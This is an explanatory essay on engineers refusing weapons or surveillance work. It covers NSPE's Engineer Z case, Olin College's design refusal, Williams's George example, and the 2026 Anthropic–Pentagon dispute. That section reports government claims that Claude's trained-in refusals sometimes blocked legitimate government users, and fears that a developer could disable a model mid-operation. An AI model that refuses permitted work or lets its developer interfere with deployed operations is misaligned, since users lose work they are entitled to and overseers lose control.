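In NSPE's case, Engineer Z works for a private firm that designs equipment for moving and loading live shells, bombs and missiles. According to the project documents, the equipment is meant both to make accidental explosions less likely and to help soldiers load weapons faster and more reliably. Z specifies the safety interlocks (controls that block dangerous actions) and supervises the testing of prototypes. During design reviews, Z begins to have doubts. In an email to the firm's leaders, Z promises to finish the project but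 asks to move afterwards to a team that doesn't work on munitions.

The board considered two questions:

1. May Z ethically take part, knowing that the project is meant both to protect military personnel and to deliver lethal force more effectively?
2. May Z ethically tell the firm that Z will finish this project but refuse future munitions work?

The board answered that Z may take part in a project meant to protect military personnel and may also decline as a matter of conscience to help make lethal force more effective. It answered yes to the second question.

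NSPE's board reasoned that protecting people from accidents, soldiers or not, fits the duty to put public safety first. It found little precedent on lethal work. Three earlier defence cases concerned ordinary professional problems, such as a subcontractor's faulty work or a company's improperly performed test. The board therefore relied on an opinion about engineers in the armed forces, which called following one's conscience "a fundamental human right" that no civil or military authority can remove.

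It also drew on the case of Wasser, an engineer intern who refused to design a wasteful irrigation system for a resort in a dry region. The board had accepted that refusal but thought Wasser could do more good by staying on the project and offering the client a better design. Similarly, it suggested that Z might save more lives by continuing. Z acts as a faithful agent by finishing the project and openly discloses a conflict by asking to move. If the firm can't find Z other work, Z will probably have to resign.

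The board approved of protecting soldiers and of declining lethal work, but its formal answer doesn't state whether an engineer may help make weapons deadlier, which was the hardest part of the first question. In a footnote, the board adds that it isn't deciding on the ethics of war. It comes closer to an answer in the discussion, where it accepts that some engineers will choose to build weapons and others won't. In practice, the opinion leaves the choice to each engineer and offers no protection to one whose employer objects.

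### When nobody knows the use

Engineer Z could learn from the project documents what the equipment was for. An engineer who improves the balance of the four-legged robot has no such document, because better balance helps the robot carry a gas sensor or a rifle. An engineer who objects only to weapons work can't tell whether to object to this task.

A team's stated purpose may be a poor guide to how its work will be used. *Towards Closing the Gap Between Moral Justifications for Research and Actual Impacts* (Jackson and Scott, 2026) uses the word "sidepromising" for developing harmful technology while emphasising its hypothetical benefits. Jackson and Scott found the phrase "search and rescue" in 155 papers from one major robotics conference over 20 years. Much of this research concerns only searching, which is equally useful for surveillance or for finding people to kill. One set of training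 images, made for rescue drones, includes people running or apparently hiding under cars.

Jackson and Scott estimate that drones have helped rescue about as many people in total as drone strikes killed in Pakistan in 2010. Those strikes used large military aircraft rather than small rescue drones, which weakens the comparison. The hiding figures are also ambiguous, since a frightened child may hide from rescuers. But an engineer can still ask about a project's plans and funding. If a "rescue" project has no plan for reaching the people it finds and its only funder is an army, the engineer has good reason to doubt its stated purpose.

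One proposed remedy would require authors who promise a use for their work to provide evidence of that use within eight years. Otherwise, the publisher would remove the claim or add a note that the promise had not been met. A robot company could check its own claims much sooner. If it justified a tracking function by pointing to rescue teams, it could count how many had bought it after a year.

Uncertainty about the whole platform doesn't prevent an engineer or company from refusing part of the work. The examples below are illustrative.

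| What to refuse | Example | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| A feature | Don't write software that keeps a payload pointed at a person | An owner or integrator may write it |
| A customer | Decline an order from someone who filmed the robot with a rifle | The customer may buy from a reseller |
| An update | Don't add a follow function to robots already sold | Owners can still steer the robot after someone |
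| A release | Hold back a model that gives strong help with pathogens | A rival may release a similar model |
| A form of release | Host the model instead of publishing its weights | Some users may still get round the safeguards |

A narrow refusal also harms honest users less. An engineer can keep improving the robot's balance while refusing to connect its person-tracking software to the payload mount. Managers usually decide about customers and releases, so an engineer who objects to such a decision may only be able to argue, withhold approval or leave.

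### Design refusal at Olin College

Olin College, an engineering college in Massachusetts, has helped develop the teaching of "design refusal". MIT Media Lab's *The Art of Saying "No"* defines this as engineers deciding not to take on projects or build technologies that may harm the public. The idea arose at Olin in autumn 2019, when a student team was working for a charity that fought human trafficking. For more than a year, the charity had searched escort websites by hand for advertisements that might involve victims. It wanted a web scraper, a program that collects such data automatically, to find more of them.

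*Why STEM Students Need to Learn Design Refusal*, an essay from the American college association AAC&U, describes a team of students who all refused to build a tool for a charity. Their adviser, Erhardt Graeff, had pointed out that the tool could collect data on voluntary sex workers without their consent and pass it to the police. The students would have had no say over whom the charity targeted or with whom it shared the data. They also worried that the charity planned to get victims out of immediate danger but not to support them afterwards.

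Shreya Chowdhary, one of the students, said nobody had ever told her that "saying 'no' was a valid conclusion". Engineering courses train students to solve every problem they are given, so a student may see an unsolved problem as a personal failure. The essay also warns against refusing at the first hint of a side effect, which would make engineers useless and leave people without tools they need.

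Some refusals lead to a better project. Chelsea Barabas, a researcher at MIT, proposed to study an algorithm that judges use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Her community partners didn't want more research on reducing the algorithm's bias and urged her to study the judges instead, which changed the direction of her work. Mike Baiocchi, a Stanford professor, helps the Brazilian government fight trafficking with data that identify corrupt companies rather than individual victims. The government also has programmes to support victims, but Baiocchi still thinks it might one day misuse the work.

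The students' reasons were good because they concerned this particular charity and tool, and because a promise to be careful would not have given them control over the data. But refusing also had a downside, since the scraper might have found people the charity missed. The students could have offered to build it on certain conditions, such as that the charity delete data on people it had no reason to think were victims and arrange support for those it found. If the charity had rejected those conditions, refusing would have been even easier to justify.

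### Pledges about police and military work

Some roboticists refuse to work for certain customers, whatever the project. In 2020, researchers signed an open letter called "No Justice, No Robots", pledging not to work with the police. Benjamin Kuipers, a robotics researcher at the University of Michigan, has declined military funding for decades. These commitments go further than the 2022 industry letter, which opposed arming robots but did not object to selling unarmed ones to armies.

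A pledge not to work for certain customers is easy to follow because the researcher doesn't need to predict how anyone will use the work. It also stops an employer from introducing an objectionable use gradually, starting with harmless inspections. But it rules out some work that few people would oppose, such as a police robot that examines a suspicious package so that an officer doesn't have to. It also does little to control who uses a publicly available platform, since the police can still buy the robot or download the researcher's code.

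### Whether defence work can be a duty

Many engineers think they have a duty to do defence work, or at least no reason to avoid it. People who live under an army's protection benefit from its equipment, and someone has to make that equipment. If a country is resisting an invasion, better drones may save its citizens' lives. Refusal can also make soldiers less safe, because if every careful engineer refuses to work on munitions loaders, less careful engineers will design the safety interlocks.

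This argument is persuasive when the cause is just and the engineer knows who will use the equipment, but it doesn't oblige engineers to work on every weapon for every government. Companies export weapons, and governments change, so equipment designed to defend one country may help another attack its neighbours or its own citizens. An engineer can also support national defence while refusing to work on one kind of weapon, just as a doctor can support medicine while refusing to perform one procedure.

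In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams published a story to test the claim that refusing work leaves it to worse people. George, a chemist with a new doctorate, can't find a job. His health is poor, and his wife's work puts a strain on their small children. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the post will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and would pursue the research more zealously.

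If only consequences matter, George should obviously take the job, because his family would gain and the research would go more slowly. Williams doubted that this was right. He thought it treated George's deepest commitments as just one more preference to weigh, when they are part of what makes his life his own. On this view, George has a special responsibility for what he does himself, distinct from his responsibility for what someone else will do if he refuses.

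Even someone who cares only about consequences should be cautious about applying the story to real jobs, because Williams stipulated that the zealous chemist would certainly take the post if George refused. Suppose the zealot would do 10 units of harmful work a year, George would do 6, and an empty post would produce none. George then reduces harm by taking the job only if the chance that the zealot would otherwise take it is above 60%. Such a replacement may be likely for an ordinary programming job, but less so for a scientist with rare skills.

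The story also requires George to be a reluctant weapons researcher. If he deliberately works slowly while pretending to do his best, he deceives his employer and violates the duties of honesty and faithful service in NSPE's code. An engineer on a general-purpose platform is in a better position because safety is part of her job. She can openly argue for a lock on the payload mount, and the company may benefit from it. Her argument for staying is credible if she can name safeguards she has won or has a real chance of winning. If managers reject every safeguard she proposes, her staying no longer makes the product safer.

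### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

In 2026 a refusal by Anthropic led to a major legal dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) states that American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and that in July 2025 the department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the order, Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and attack a target by itself.

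In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Two days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

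On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws.

Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to choose and attack targets, and that AI enables surveillance on a scale that existing laws didn't anticipate. Amodei accepted that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers.

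The department argued that a supplier must not be able to veto lawful military operations. Emil Michael, an under secretary, warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in one operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record connect this episode to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael also claimed that Anthropic had wanted the department to call it for permission in real time before making an exception to its restrictions. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation, and the California court found no evidence that the company had tried to stop it.

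Joel Thayer of AFPI, a policy institute that supported the government in court, argues that those most accountable to the public should set the terms of war. He says a company may decline the government's business but can't embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This is a good reason for the department to buy a different model, but it doesn't justify requiring a company that makes parts for the army to stop using Claude for its payroll.

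### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found it undisputed that Anthropic can't see, change or shut down Claude once the model is running on the department's systems. The government had switched from warning that Anthropic might interfere during an operation to warning that it might sabotage an update. Michael had also emailed Anthropic the day after the designation that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract, which is hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage. Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. Her ruling still lets the department choose another supplier, as *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) emphasises.

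On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law in Lin's case concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system, but the law in this case covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that the latter requires no bad motive. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which had sometimes stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The department would also need new versions, with whatever restrictions Anthropic put into them. The majority also held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

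Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate", in a list that begins with sabotage, means deceptive subversion, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. Bot Mutiny also reports her warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to choose between agreeing to the Secretary's demands and risking the same label.

The majority is right that a model refusal mid-operation could be dangerous, however good the developer's motives. But the two disputed restrictions were contract terms, and the California court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The model refusals on record are also less alarming in context. In the incident the government cited most, a health agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to solve the problem. The department can test each new version before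 adopting it and reject one that refuses too much, although testing may miss rare refusals.

The designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force, while Lin's order blocks the other designation and the wider boycott. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

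### What protects those who refuse

In most of the United States, employers can usually dismiss people for almost any reason, so an employee who refuses lawful work has little legal protection. Courts in many states protect workers who refuse to break the law, but building a robot that someone else may misuse is normally legal. Whistleblower rules, such as those in California's SB 53, protect certain people who report dangers, but not people who decline a task. An engineer who wants to refuse should therefore object early and in writing, and propose an alternative, as Engineer Z did by asking for a transfer.

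Engineers are safer when they refuse together, because a company can replace one person more easily than a whole team. Rare skills also protect them. AAC&U notes that Axon, which makes the Taser, created an AI ethics board after its executives realised they "wouldn't be able to hire the best engineers" without one.

Companies can generally turn down customers, but Anthropic's experience shows that a government can make refusal very expensive. The company told the California court that reinstating the blocked measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the maximum value of its $200 million agreement. A small robot maker might not survive such a loss. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the appeals ruling exposes other American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.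 Lin's ruling gives those firms some protection from retaliation for public criticism, but the appeals ruling makes it easier for the government to present punishment as a response to a contract dispute.

Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did groups of retired military officers and former judges. This support may encourage other companies, though it didn't persuade the majority of the appeals court.

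### Whether refusal changes the outcome

In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage with AI, and the company decided not to renew it. The protest changed what Google did for a while, but it didn't keep AI out of military work. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors. By June 2026 the Pentagon was testing Google's models, along with OpenAI's and xAI's, as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

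Two other refusals had more effect on their immediate targets. In 2018 more than 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over a laboratory it had opened with an arms company. They ended the boycott within days, after KAIST's president promised that the university would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. In June 2022 Axon announced plans for a drone armed with a Taser, although most of its ethics board had advised against even a trial. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project, though public anger may also have influenced that decision.

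Anthropic's refusal kept its two restrictions in place but didn't stop the Pentagon from seeking other suppliers. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In an internal memo that a news site later published, Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, dismissed the safeguards in that agreement as "safety theater". Whether Anthropic's refusal prevented any particular use of AI depends on what the replacements allow, which the court records don't establish.

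These famous cases are a poor sample of refusals, because people rarely write about the engineer who persuades a manager to drop a feature or the one who resigns and is quickly replaced. A company could learn more by recording each feature, sale or release it refuses and checking a year later whether someone else has supplied it.
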